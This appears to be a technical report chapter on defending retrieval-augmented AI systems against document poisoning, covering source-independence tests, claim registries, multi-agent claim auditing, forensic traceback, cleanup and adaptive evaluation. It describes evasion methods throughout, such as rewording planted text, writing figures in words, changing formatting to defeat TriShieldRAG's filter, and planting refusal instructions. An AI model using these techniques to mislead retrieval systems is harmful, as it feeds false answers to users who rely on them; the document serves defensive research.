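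Google now lists attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam, and pages that break its rules may rank lower or disappear from its results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the company added this wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules cover AI answers. Enforcement is difficult because, as Search Engine Journal points out, a planted comment reads like ordinary advice and sits on a page that AI tools would have read anyway. The policy applies only to Google Search, so operators of other systems still have to check sources themselves.

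### Four tests of independence

The most informative test is to ask how each source could know the fact, then look for the primary record, such as the library's own notice for its opening hours or the official register for a company's directors. Two newspapers that each phoned the library are independent reporters of what its staff said, but two that relied on the same directory are not. None of the Apollo-9's reviewers could have handled the product, and a search for its manufacturer would have found nothing, however many reviews the operator published.

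The next step is for the system, or a person, to compare the companies that own the sites, the named authors and whoever supplied the articles. A domain name alone is weak evidence. Google's spam rules describe people who buy an expired domain for its reputation, such as a former school website that now carries casino content. They also describe reputable sites that host articles supplied by outside advertisers. The check should therefore identify who wrote the page and who controlled the site when it was published.

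Sources with separate owners can still work together. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated posts by members of a Reddit forum briefly caused DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The posts may have come from many people, but those people had agreed on the false story. Reddit took no action against the forum because it considered the content obvious satire.

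The date of first publication can show which page the others copied. Archived copies and the system's crawl records are better evidence of that date than the one printed on a page, which its owner can change. If every later page repeats the earliest one and adds no new evidence, the pages together count as one source. A later date does not prove copying, since a second reporter may have checked the same fact a day later.

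Shared wording is easy to test automatically, but shared mistakes are more revealing. Accurate pages about a library will give the same opening hours whether or not their writers copied. If three pages also misspell the librarian's name in the same way, copying is the most likely explanation. Different wording is weak evidence of independence, because a language model can rewrite an article in seconds. Google's rules list synonym swaps and automatic translation as ways to disguise copied text. A strict similarity filter missed nearly all the reworded groups that Lee and Kim created.

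After these tests, the system can put documents with a common origin into one group and give each group one vote in the aggregation methods described earlier. Documents of uncertain origin should share a group until someone finds evidence that they are separate. Otherwise an attacker could gain extra votes by hiding who owns each site. This cautious rule will sometimes group together honest sources that are independent.

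### When only one source has the fact

Requiring two independent sources delays or excludes true facts that only one source has reported. In Louck's tests, the agent completed 96% of legitimate tasks when two confirmations could raise an item's authority, and 77% when nothing could raise it. The tests supplied those confirmations. When only one confirmation was available, the system always asked the user to confirm the action. How often two independent trusted sources exist for an ordinary request is unknown, and Louck leaves that question to future work.

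Requiring a second source can easily do more harm than good. Suppose 100 of a system's questions have only one source each, and 95 of those sources are right. The requirement prevents 5 wrong answers but withholds 95 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one wrong answer is worth losing 19 correct ones. That could be true for questions about drug doses, but almost certainly not for questions about a café's opening hours.

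Some new facts can never have an independent second source. For example, every other page about an amendment to the building regulations depends on the issuing department's text, so a system that waited for corroboration would only collect copies. The system instead needs the proof of origin described earlier. Under Louck's rule, information from an authenticated and trusted channel needs no further confirmation.

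For other facts with a single source, the system can answer and name the source. For example, it can tell a customer, "One post on the company's forum reports that reinstalling the driver fixed this error." This offers a possible solution without presenting it as established. Attributing the hot-dog ranking to Germain's personal website would have let readers judge the claim, although some readers will ignore the attribution.

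A system that is about to act on a fact needs more than attribution. Louck recommends two independent confirmations for routine, reversible actions, more for large payments or changes to access rights, and the user's approval for the most serious actions. For medical or legal answers, an operator could similarly withhold a claim that has only one unauthenticated source until a person finds the primary record.

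Any requirement for corroboration has to count independent origins rather than documents. An attacker can meet a document count by publishing a second page, but the only customer to have found a fix for a rare error usually has no one else to confirm it. A system that counted documents would therefore accept the dozen reviews of the Apollo-9 and reject the customer's forum post.

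## Checking claims before an answer is used, and removing poison afterwards

A genuine, independent source can still contain a wrong figure. The last check before the system gives an answer therefore examines individual claims, which are statements in a document or answer that can be true or false.

Suppose a builder asks an assistant for the minimum width of a staircase, and the drafted answer is 900 mm. A claim check has four steps:

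1. The system extracts the claim as a short record: staircase, minimum width, 900 mm.
2. It looks up the same item in an authoritative record that the attacker cannot write to, such as a table the operator copied from the official regulations.
3. It compares the two values, including their units, dates and conditions, because a width for private houses may not apply to schools.
4. If the values match, it gives the answer. If the record has no entry, it can qualify the answer by naming the source, or abstain. If the record has a different value, it withholds the draft until someone finds out which value is current.

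The system can also check the retrieved documents this way before the model writes anything, which keeps false claims from reaching the model.

### Cordon-MAS: an answering model that never reads the documents

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work among four language-model agents with different access rights:

- The Extractor is the only agent that reads the retrieved documents. It turns each factual statement into a claim card listing an entity, a relation, an object and the source document. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes Coltsfoot, supports, sleep.
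- The Auditor reads only the cards and compares claims from different documents.
- The Gate reads the claims that pass and decides whether they answer the question, fall short or conflict.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims.

The Auditor gives each claim c a risk score:

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

I(c) is how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and S(c) is the share of claims about the same entity in other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half the other claims agree with it, it scores 0.45 and passes.

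This audit checks claims against the other retrieved documents instead of an authoritative record, so a true claim that appears in only one document can score as badly as a false one. This is probably one reason the system refuses so often. The table gives averages over five question sets of about 50 questions each.

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 27.5% | 2.1% |
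| Questions answered, no attack | 100% | 60% |
| Correct share of the answers given | 46% to 67% | 78% to 86% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | About 53% | About 49% |

Ordinary RAG answered slightly more questions correctly than Cordon-MAS, but it was wrong on about 47% of them, compared with about 11% for Cordon-MAS. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, let 14.3% of attacks succeed in the same test. Cordon-MAS takes about 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much.

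Yu and colleagues argue that a model can detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. When they prompted an ordinary model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text, attack success fell only from 34% to 24%. They attribute this to the influence that any text in a language model's input has on its output. That influence is real but may be too small to change the answer. A second prompt-based defence, which first classified the documents as safe or dangerous, cut attack success to 10%.

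Keeping raw text away from the answering model should stop hidden instructions and persuasive wording, but a card can still contain a false claim. When Yu and colleagues removed the Auditor, attack success rose from 6% to 41%, even though the Synthesizer still received no documents. Most of the protection against false facts therefore seems to come from comparing claims.

That comparison fails when the attacker plants several documents that support one another. Such attacks got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. The headline result also varies between samples of questions. On SciFact, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the main test and 26.5% of the time in another sample.

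### A registry of values for altered figures

Checking a claim against an outside record can show that it is false even when every retrieved document repeats it. Patil built a checker for figures in government documents, described in *Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation in Government RAG Systems* (2026). It is called RAGShield, the same name as Patil's framework for signatures and source trust. The checker is designed for cases where an insider with valid credentials changes a number in an official document.

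Filters based on embeddings miss such changes because the passage is still about the same subject. Many embedding models average the representations of all the tokens in a text. If a number takes up t of the n tokens, Patil argues that changing it moves the embedding by at most:

(t ÷ n) × B

B is the largest change in any one token's representation. In a 200-token passage with a two-token number, the limit is 1% of B. The formula doesn't include the size of the numerical change, because the model treats "15" and "65" as different tokens rather than as quantities 50 apart.

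The proof has a gap because it assumes that only the number's own tokens change, whereas in most modern embedding models each token's representation also depends on the surrounding text. The measurements are better evidence. Raising one tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the two versions. Patil tested 174 such changes with two embedding models, and a filter that flagged any shift above 0.05 caught none of them.

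The checker uses pattern rules to find dollar amounts and percentages and link each one to an entity and a condition, producing records such as "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars." If a sentence doesn't name the entity, the checker takes it from a nearby sentence. It then looks for the same item in a registry of values from other sources and gives one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the other sources in the registry show |
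|---|---|
| Verified | At least two have the item, and more than 80% of them agree |
| Disputed | At least two have the item, and some agree, but no more than 80% |
| Suspicious | None of the sources that have the item agrees |
| Unverified | No other source has the item, or only one does and it agrees |

If three sources give the deduction as $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, the verdict is "suspicious". The system then replaces the passage with one that contains the agreed value.

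Patil tested the checker on 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax agency. It caught all 430 altered figures, while a filter based on embeddings missed 82%. But all 430 alterations involved values that appeared in at least two passages. Only 86 of the 199 distinct items in the registry did, so the result doesn't cover the other 113, for which there was nothing to compare.

The test for false positives was also too easy. It used 100 Wikipedia passages with no government figures in them, so the checker had nothing to flag, and we don't know how often it would flag a correct figure in a real tax document. A similar table of official values had no measurable effect in tests by He, so operators should test a registry on the system that will use it.

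An adaptive attacker can also write the number in a form that the pattern rules don't recognise, such as words instead of digits. This worked in 30.9% of 139 attempts. Patil argues that unusual forms also make the number harder for the answering model to use, but a capable model can easily read a number written in words. A language model could replace the pattern rules for extracting claims, but it would cost more and its errors would be less predictable.

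The registry in the IRS test came from the same collection it was checking. That makes it easy to build, but an attacker who has already altered most copies of a figure can make the false value look verified. A registry copied from the issuing agency through a separate channel avoids this.

Genuine amendments are as much a problem for a registry as for a manifest, so Patil adds a calendar of expected changes. New US tax values, for example, usually appear in October or November and take effect on 1 January. A change at any other time triggers a manual review. A forged change that arrives in the right month would pass the calendar check, so someone still has to confirm even expected changes with the agency. Until then, the system should hold the new passage for review and not automatically substitute the old value, which may no longer be correct.

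### Checking documents against the model's own knowledge

When no registry exists, a system can use what the language model learned in training. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this in the second of two filtering stages. The first stage removes documents that both cluster suspiciously and differ from a small set of verified ones. In the second, a language model compares each remaining document with the question, the other retrieved documents and its own knowledge. It labels each document trustworthy, irrelevant, conflicting or poisoned, and answers only from the trustworthy ones.

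With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, at the heaviest poisoning level, SeCon-RAG reduced attack success from 81.8% to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 11.9% to 83.6%. TrustRAG, which also uses the model's knowledge, did almost as well, with 2.7% attack success and 80.9% accuracy. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, fewer attacks succeeded against TrustRAG (3.0%) than against SeCon-RAG (10.9%).

When Si and colleagues removed the second stage in a test with a Mistral model, attack success on HotpotQA rose from 8% to 56%. The stage makes three comparisons at once, so this test doesn't show how much the model's own knowledge contributed.

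In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) screen retrieved documents in three layers, and they measured the third, a knowledge check, separately. The first layer groups the documents by similarity and keeps the largest group, and the second removes documents that begin by copying the question. In the third, a model answers the question without any documents, then compares each document's claim with its own answer. TRIS drops a document only if its claim strongly contradicts the model's answer and there is no evidence of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, or the call to it fails, TRIS keeps the document.

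The table gives attack success on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. In the reworded attack, the planted documents paraphrase the question to evade the second layer. The two columns come from different retrieval set-ups, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Original attack | Reworded attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 45% |
| Knowledge check alone | 68% | Not reported |
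| First two layers | 3% | 32% |
| All three layers | 9% | 15% |

The knowledge check did nothing by itself, but it halved the success of reworded attacks that the other layers had missed and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. It made results slightly worse against the original attack because it sometimes discarded genuine passages whose wording differed from what the model predicted. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question in the test with reworded attacks, so Munir and colleagues recommend running it only when the first two layers disagree, unless the operator expects reworded attacks.

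Keeping documents that the model can't confirm matters most for recent and private facts. Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The knowledge check abstained on all ten and removed none of the 50 genuine documents. A rule that removed every document the model couldn't confirm could have discarded all 50.

But when the check abstains, it gives no protection on such facts, where retrieval is most needed. The first two layers removed all 30 planted documents in this test, but they rely on similarity and copied wording, which a different attack might not show. The exception for updates is another weakness, because a forged amendment can contain its own evidence of an update.

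For recent and private facts, the operator therefore needs a registry or a confirmed source.

### Auditing a collection for contradictions

An operator can look for conflicting claims across a whole collection before anyone asks a question. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes one way to do this. A language model extracts facts from every document as an entity, a relation and a value, and stores each fact with its source. The audit groups facts that share an entity and relation, then flags any group in which two documents give different values. Grouping avoids comparing every pair of documents.

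The collection's consistency score is:

1 − (entity–relation pairs with conflicting values ÷ all entity–relation pairs)

The test used five clean documents on physics, medicine, history, geography and biology, along with altered copies containing false values. The clean set produced 545 pairs and no conflicts. Adding the altered copies brought the total to 882 pairs, 58 of them in conflict, for a score of 0.93. The list of conflicts is more useful than the score because it shows which documents a reviewer needs to open.

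The audit finds only what the model extracts, which was 34 of 40 selected facts overall but just five of the nine about history. The automatic comparison ignores only differences in capital letters and accents, so it would treat "exact value" and "precise value" as different relations and miss a conflict between them. Some flags may also be false alarms, as when two documents correctly give the old and new versions of a rule. Storing an effective date with each fact would help with those.

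González and Díaz also checked answers against the retrieved text. In four cases they describe, the answer was correct but the model had also received a contradictory passage, such as one giving the speed of light as 250,000 km/s. Testing only the answers would miss those passages, even though the false value might appear in an answer if the model or wording changed.

The researchers recommend inspecting the sources after a flag rather than automatically rejecting the answer. This is sensible because the audit can show that two documents disagree without showing which is wrong. It also finds nothing when the only document on a subject is false, or when every copy contains the same error. The test collections were small and artificial, and both researchers work for Mentomy AI, whose platform they used. An independent test on a real company's documents would be more informative.

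### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

Requiring an authoritative record for every claim would make a system almost useless for ordinary questions. The evidence should depend on what a wrong answer could do. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, H the harm if someone acts on the error, and C the cost of having a person check it. If the person can reliably find the error, the check is worthwhile when:

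p × H > C

Suppose a phone call to confirm a fact costs £5 in staff time. For a £5,000 payment to a new bank account, the call is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.1%. For a café's opening hours, where a mistake might waste £10 of someone's time, it is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

None of the tests described here could establish an error rate below 0.1%. Even 430 attacks without a miss show only that the true miss rate on similar attacks is probably below about 0.7%. A person therefore needs to confirm large payments even if the automatic checks find nothing wrong.

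Patil proposes a way to estimate the harm from a wrong figure:

harm = |wrong value − correct value| × sensitivity of the question

This is a reasonable way to decide which figures to protect first, but it doesn't measure money lost. A $500 error in a tax deduction changes the tax owed by less than $500, while one wrong figure on a popular service can mislead thousands of people. Even a small error in a safety value may put it past a dangerous limit. The operator has to consider these effects when setting the sensitivity.

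The following rule extends Louck's advice on actions to answers as well:

| Use of the answer | Evidence required | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Casual reply, such as opening hours | One relevant source, named in the answer | Say that no source was found |
| Advice with a financial cost, such as a tax threshold | A match in an authoritative record, or two independent sources | Qualify the answer and direct the user to the official page |
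| Routine action that is easy to reverse | Two independent trusted confirmations | Ask the user to approve the action |
| Large payment or change of bank details | A match in an authoritative record and a person's approval | Do not act |
| Safety value, such as a drug dose or load limit | The current primary record, confirmed by a qualified person | Abstain and refer the question to that person |

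A person should also confirm any consequential claim that conflicts with the registry or that changed outside its usual schedule. The reviewer has to open the primary record or reach the issuer through contact details that didn't come from the suspect document. Rereading the retrieved passages isn't enough, because the attacker may have written them.

If one contradictory document is enough to make the system abstain, an attacker can block a correct answer without persuading anyone of a false one. A registry limits this problem because the system can answer from the confirmed value while a reviewer examines the conflict.

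### Tracing a bad answer to its documents

Some false answers will still reach users, whose reports can help the operator find the cause. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that starts with a user's question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the top K texts for that question and uses a language model to judge whether each one led to the wrong answer. It sets aside those that did and retrieves again, stopping once it has found K texts that it judges harmless.

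The search is repeated because removing the first planted texts can bring others into the results. Suppose an attacker planted eight texts and K is five. The first search returns five planted texts, and the second returns the other three with two genuine ones. The third returns only genuine texts, so the process stops. If the model judges every text correctly, 15 judgements are enough, however large the collection is.

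Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that this worked against three attacks on three collections, and against two more designed to evade it. The search is practical for an operator using a commercial model because it doesn't need access to the model's internal workings. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, describes later methods that locate the corrupted text within a document, down to individual characters.

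A wrong answer may be the model's own mistake rather than the result of an attack. Someone may also maliciously report a correct answer as wrong. Because RAGForensics prompts its judging model to ignore background knowledge, the judging model could then flag the genuine documents that support the answer as poisoned. The operator should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong before removing any documents.

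### Deleting the documents and everything made from them

Removing a document from the main store may leave copies of its claim elsewhere. In He's tests, a false value still reached the model through graph descriptions after a filter had withheld the planted text. Recovery therefore has to cover everything that the system made from the document:

1. Move the document to quarantine, where the retriever can't find it. Keeping a copy preserves evidence and allows the operator to restore a document removed by mistake. Its hash can also block an identical upload.
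2. Delete its chunks and embeddings from every copy of the index, including any backup that could later replace the live version.
3. Delete the summaries, saved notes, graph entries and registry values that came from it. If a graph description combines several documents, rebuild it from those that remain.
4. Clear cached answers, which are stored replies that the system reuses to save time. Otherwise it may keep giving the false answer without searching the cleaned collection.
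5. Ask the original question again in several different wordings, and check both the answers and the documents retrieved.

Graph links need checking as well as text. In work by Fei and colleagues on AI agents' memories, an untrusted change to the graph altered which records the system selected. If every selected record had an approved source, a check on the records alone would miss the change.

If the system recorded which documents went into each summary and cached answer, it can delete only the affected items. Without that record, the safest course is to clear the whole cache and rebuild all the summaries, which is slower and more expensive but less likely to leave the false claim behind.

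The operator should then examine other documents from the same account or source and close the channel that let the poison in. The operator can use the answer logs to identify people who received the false answer. If it concerned a payment or a drug dose, they need a correction immediately, before the technical clean-up is finished.

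## Testing the combined defence

An operator who has combined several of these checks still has to find out whether they work together. Good results for each check separately don't settle that, because two checks that rely on the same information can fail on the same document. A full test has six steps, and it should run on a private copy of the index so that no planted document reaches a user:

1. Write down the threat model: which channels the attacker can write to, how many documents they can add, which questions they target and what they know about the defence.
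2. Measure the system when nobody is attacking it, with the defence and without it.
3. Attack each layer with the others switched off, then attack the whole system.
4. Let the attacker adapt to the defence, and attack again.
5. Use enough questions, and repeat every run.
6. Report accuracy, refusals and other mistakes beside attack success.

### Choosing the attack and the starting point

Most tests use a fixed list of questions the attacker knows in advance. A real attacker may have a broader aim, such as changing the answer to any question about a particular company. Of the 64 attack papers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 31 go beyond a fixed list, either to future questions or to private records the attacker has yet to discover. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers do. If the threat model includes broad attacks, the test needs some questions the tester did not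 have in mind when writing the planted documents.

Tests should also vary the number of planted documents, because a detector that catches one may miss several. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that measure the spread of the top five passages' retrieval scores, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of clean results. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, two of the detectors caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the answer contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages per question, they caught none of 96 such cases. A single planted passage probably stands out because it scores much higher than the rest, whereas five can fill the list with similar scores.

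Kumar and Sahaym want researchers to report, for every test, how many poisoned texts contain the target question word for word and how many fall within the normal range of lengths for clean texts. These figures are meant to expose giveaways that make poisoned texts too easy to detect. They are only a warning sign, since they were misleading in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

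The clean run in step 2 reveals problems that an attack can hide, such as a strict overlap rule throwing away good documents. It should use the same approximate search settings as the live system. In the tests of *TriShieldRAG*, the fastest setting found only 72% of the passages that an exhaustive search would have ranked in the top five, compared with 98% for a slower one. When the search misses a genuine passage, a less relevant one can take its place, which helps the attacker.

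### TriShieldRAG against a fixed and an adapted attack

TriShieldRAG shows why step 4 matters, because the researchers who built it, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, also broke it. It has three layers:

- **Text filter:** it scores each document for repetitive wording and other surface patterns, and blocks any that score 0.5 or more.
- **Trust reranker:** it scores the remaining documents by source, consistency with one another and relevance, using the formula given earlier, and drops any below 0.35.
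- **Three-model vote:** Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each answer from the documents that are left, and the system accepts an answer if at least two agree. Otherwise it removes the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and accepts the result of a second vote, whatever it is.

Mohanty and colleagues used the texts that Zou and colleagues had released, with five planted documents for each of 100 questions per collection. The system retrieved five documents per question. The adapted attack changed only the formatting around the false statements. The table gives average attack success over four runs on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA.

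| Collection | Attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The text filter relied on surface formatting that the attacker controlled. During the fixed attack, it blocked planted documents for 99 of the 100 Natural Questions, so the other layers were barely tested and the 1% result is little evidence of how well they work. After the formatting changed, the filter blocked none of the 500 planted documents.

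The researchers confirmed this by running every adapted document through the filter before they measured attack success. Any adaptive test should include that step, because without it a low success rate could mean either that the defence held or that the attempt to evade it had failed.

They conclude that TriShieldRAG gave no protection and did harm on Natural Questions, where it scored six points worse than no defence. (The paper's text gives seven points, but its table shows six.) That holds for the adapted attack, but a real attacker would choose whichever attack worked better against each system. On Natural Questions, the better attack succeeded 79% of the time without a defence and 62% against TriShieldRAG. On HotpotQA, the figures were 89% and 85%.

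By that comparison, the filter had some value, because evading it made the attack weaker on Natural Questions. But it gave far less protection than a fall from 79% to 1% suggests, and a more skilled attacker might remove that protection altogether.

Some other defences, such as the demand-based detector by Pathak and Sharma, have yet to face this step.

### Why the later layers failed too

The reranker's consistency score measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents. Planted documents that all support one false claim share a lot of vocabulary. When there are enough of them, they score higher than the genuine documents, so the check helps the attacker.

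Mohanty and colleagues had predicted that this would happen when planted documents made up half of the results. They then measured the tipping point on three collections.

| Collection | Predicted tipping point | Measured tipping point | Planted documents needed in a top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| MS MARCO | 0.50 | 0.56 | 3 |

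The estimate for Natural Questions was stable, at 0.209 for one half of the questions and 0.219 for the other. The researchers also tried to predict the tipping point from the text:

tipping point ≈ G ÷ (P + G)

Here G is the average word overlap among genuine documents and P is the average among planted ones. If the planted documents resemble one another more than the genuine ones do, P is larger than G and the tipping point falls below one half. The formula gave 0.46, 0.42 and 0.51 for the three collections, far from the measured values for the first two. The researchers had also used it to predict that MS MARCO would have a tipping point below 0.21, and they withdrew it when the result was 0.56. Operators who want to use a consistency score therefore have to measure the tipping point on their own documents.

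The reranker failed even though the test gave it the answer. Each planted document carried a source label that marked it as poisoned, which gave it a source value of 0.1, while the genuine documents had 0.5. But the other two parts of the formula can outweigh the label. If a planted document scores 0.6 for both consistency and relevance, its trust score is:

0.45 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.375

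This is above the cut-off of 0.35, so a document that the system already knows to be poisoned stays in.

The vote failed because all three models read the same documents. Answering from each document separately avoids this problem. To measure the problem, the researchers bypassed the search and chose how many of the five documents were planted. In the next table, agreement is the average share of the vote for the winning answer. The last column counts the questions, out of 100, for which the system removed a genuine document after a split vote.

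| Poison fraction | Attack success | Agreement | Genuine document removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agree when their documents agree, whether or not those documents are true. Agreement was 0.94 when every document was genuine and 0.96 when every document was false, so no agreement threshold can separate the two cases.

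*TriShieldRAG* overstates its finding by describing agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. In the first five rows, agreement falls or stays level as attack success rises, as it should. It stops being a useful signal when every document is poisoned, because no genuine document is left to cause a disagreement.

The paper's explanation for the extra harm on Natural Questions is also doubtful. Mohanty and colleagues argue that after a split vote the system removed the genuine documents, because the reranker rated them least trustworthy. But the last column shows that this happened mostly when there were few or no poisoned documents, and never when there were three or more.

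The choice of models may be a better explanation. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the documents conflicted, but the two smaller models outvoted it. If the undefended system used the strongest model alone, adding two weaker ones could have made the answers worse. This is a guess, because the researchers did not name the undefended system's model or test the layers separately.

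### How far the TriShieldRAG result extends

The experiment covers one defence with one embedding model and one panel of language models. The adapted attacker was also weak. They changed only the formatting and didn't tune the text against the retriever or use the system's answers to improve the attack, so 62% is not the worst case. A real system would also lack labels that mark the poison, which could make the reranker even less effective.

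The defence may work better than it did in this test. The text filter was supposed to include a third detector for documents unlike the rest of the collection, but the researchers never set it up, so it gave every document a score of zero. A working detector might have caught some of the adapted documents.

The result is most relevant to other defences whose layers all judge the retrieved documents as a group. It is weaker evidence about a combination such as a manifest, separate answers and a registry of official values, because those checks use different information. A change that gets a document past one of them may not help it past the others. This is a reason for optimism, but the combination still needs its own test.

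### How many questions are enough

The researchers first ran a pilot with only ten questions. Attacks succeeded 50% of the time against the undefended system, 50% against an earlier set of filters and 60% against TriShieldRAG. A second run on identical inputs gave 40%, 40% and 70%. The apparent increase in attack success with TriShieldRAG grew from 10 points to 30 only because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. With 100 questions, the increase was 6 points.

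The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 6 of 10 questions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 31% to 83%. For 62 of 100, it runs from 52% to 71%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side takes about 400 questions.

Repeating a run doesn't reduce this second kind of uncertainty. TriShieldRAG's 62% had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across runs, but every run used the same 100 questions, and another 100 might give a noticeably different figure. If several questions share planted documents, as they did in Dahal and Xiong's tests, the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions.

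Comparing systems question by question is more sensitive than comparing averages. Under the adapted attack on Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG gave the attacker's answer more often than the undefended system on about 22 questions and less often on about 7. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the harm on these questions is probably real, even though the averages differ by just six points.

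### A system that refuses every question

A system that never answers has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score. The operator of the help-desk assistant from the first section might compare it with two other versions, one that refuses every question and one with a reasonable but imperfect defence.

| Result for 100 questions | No defence | Refuses everything | Imperfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|
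| Correct without an attack | 80 | 0 | 76 |
| Correct under attack | 48 | 0 | 68 |
| Attacker's answer | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Other wrong answer | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Refused | 6 | 100 | 14 |

For a help desk, the imperfect defence is probably better than refusing every question, even though its attack success rate is 6% rather than 0%. Under attack, it answers 68 questions correctly and gives 18 wrong answers of any kind. Refusing everything would be better only if one wrong answer did more harm than about four correct ones did good, which is unlikely.

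Utility retained can mislead in a similar way if the operator divides by the defence's own accuracy without an attack instead of the undefended system's. A defence that answers 10 questions correctly with or without an attack would then score 100%, although it has lost most of what the original system could do. Dividing by the 80 questions that the undefended system answers correctly without an attack gives 12.5%. The imperfect defence retains 85% by the same calculation.

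Averages can also hide mistakes that the defence itself causes. Dahal and Xiong therefore save four answers to each question, one for each combination of poison present or absent and defence on or off. If P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer and J is the share on which it introduces that answer, the net benefit is P − J. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, their adaptation of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer on 20 of 100 questions and introduced it on 20 others, for a net benefit of zero.

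That zero depended on how they scored the answers. They had searched each answer for the attacker's words, which also counts an answer that mentions the false claim in order to reject it. People who read all 40 changed answers confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, TrustRAG had questioned or rejected the claim.

A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. By this measure, TrustRAG cut successful attacks from 35 to 11, while a simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised them to 61. On Natural Questions, a keyword method adapted from RobustRAG allowed fewer successful attacks than TrustRAG under word matching (42 versus 46) but more under the language model's judgement (20 versus 7).

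The choice of scoring does not always matter this much. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports both kinds of score, and its proposed defence ranked first under both.

When the model judge used by Dahal and Xiong gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it agreed with human reviewers in 64 of 69 cases. But it often gave no definite verdict, including on whether 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct. TrustRAG may therefore avoid some false answers by being vague, so a person should read a sample of the answers without a definite verdict before the operator relies on the score.

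### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of defences. They tested 13 attacks against 7 defences, with 100 questions for each type of attack, and ran every test five times. Seven of the attacks are designed to make the system give a particular answer, and the other six to make it refuse to answer.

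The table covers three of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Each pair gives accuracy, then attack success. For the refusal attack, success means the system refused.

| Defence | Attack by Zou and colleagues | CorruptRAG | Planted instruction to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% / 62% | 4% / 88% | 15% / 85% |
| Rewording the question | 25% / 62% | 4% / 83% | 11% / 88% |
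| InstructRAG | 39% / 57% | 37% / 62% | 79% / 7% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% / 58% | 23% / 69% | 78% / 8% |
| RobustRAG | 43% / 31% | 46% / 26% | 42% / 53% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% / 60% | 4% / 89% | 15% / 85% |
| Filter on embedding size | 27% / 61% | 4% / 89% | 15% / 85% |
| TrustRAG | 68% / 5% | 70% / 4% | 75% / 1% |

TrustRAG was the most effective defence, keeping attack success at 6% or less for all 13 attacks on this collection. RobustRAG roughly halved the success of Zou's attack and did better against CorruptRAG. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model uses the retrieved text, worked well against attempts to cause refusals but much less well against false facts. The two filters had almost no effect.

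One of the 13 attacks had no effect on the undefended system, which answered 99% of its questions correctly, so that test gives a rough idea of how much each defence itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell to 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG also had a 14% attack success rate in this test, presumably because its own refusals were counted as successful attacks.

The results also depended heavily on how much correct information the collection held. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added many more texts with the right answers to Natural Questions, the success rate of Zou's attack against the undefended system fell from 62% to 3%, and CorruptRAG's from 88% to 20%. A company index with one document per fact is closer to the original collection, or has even less correct information to counter an attack.

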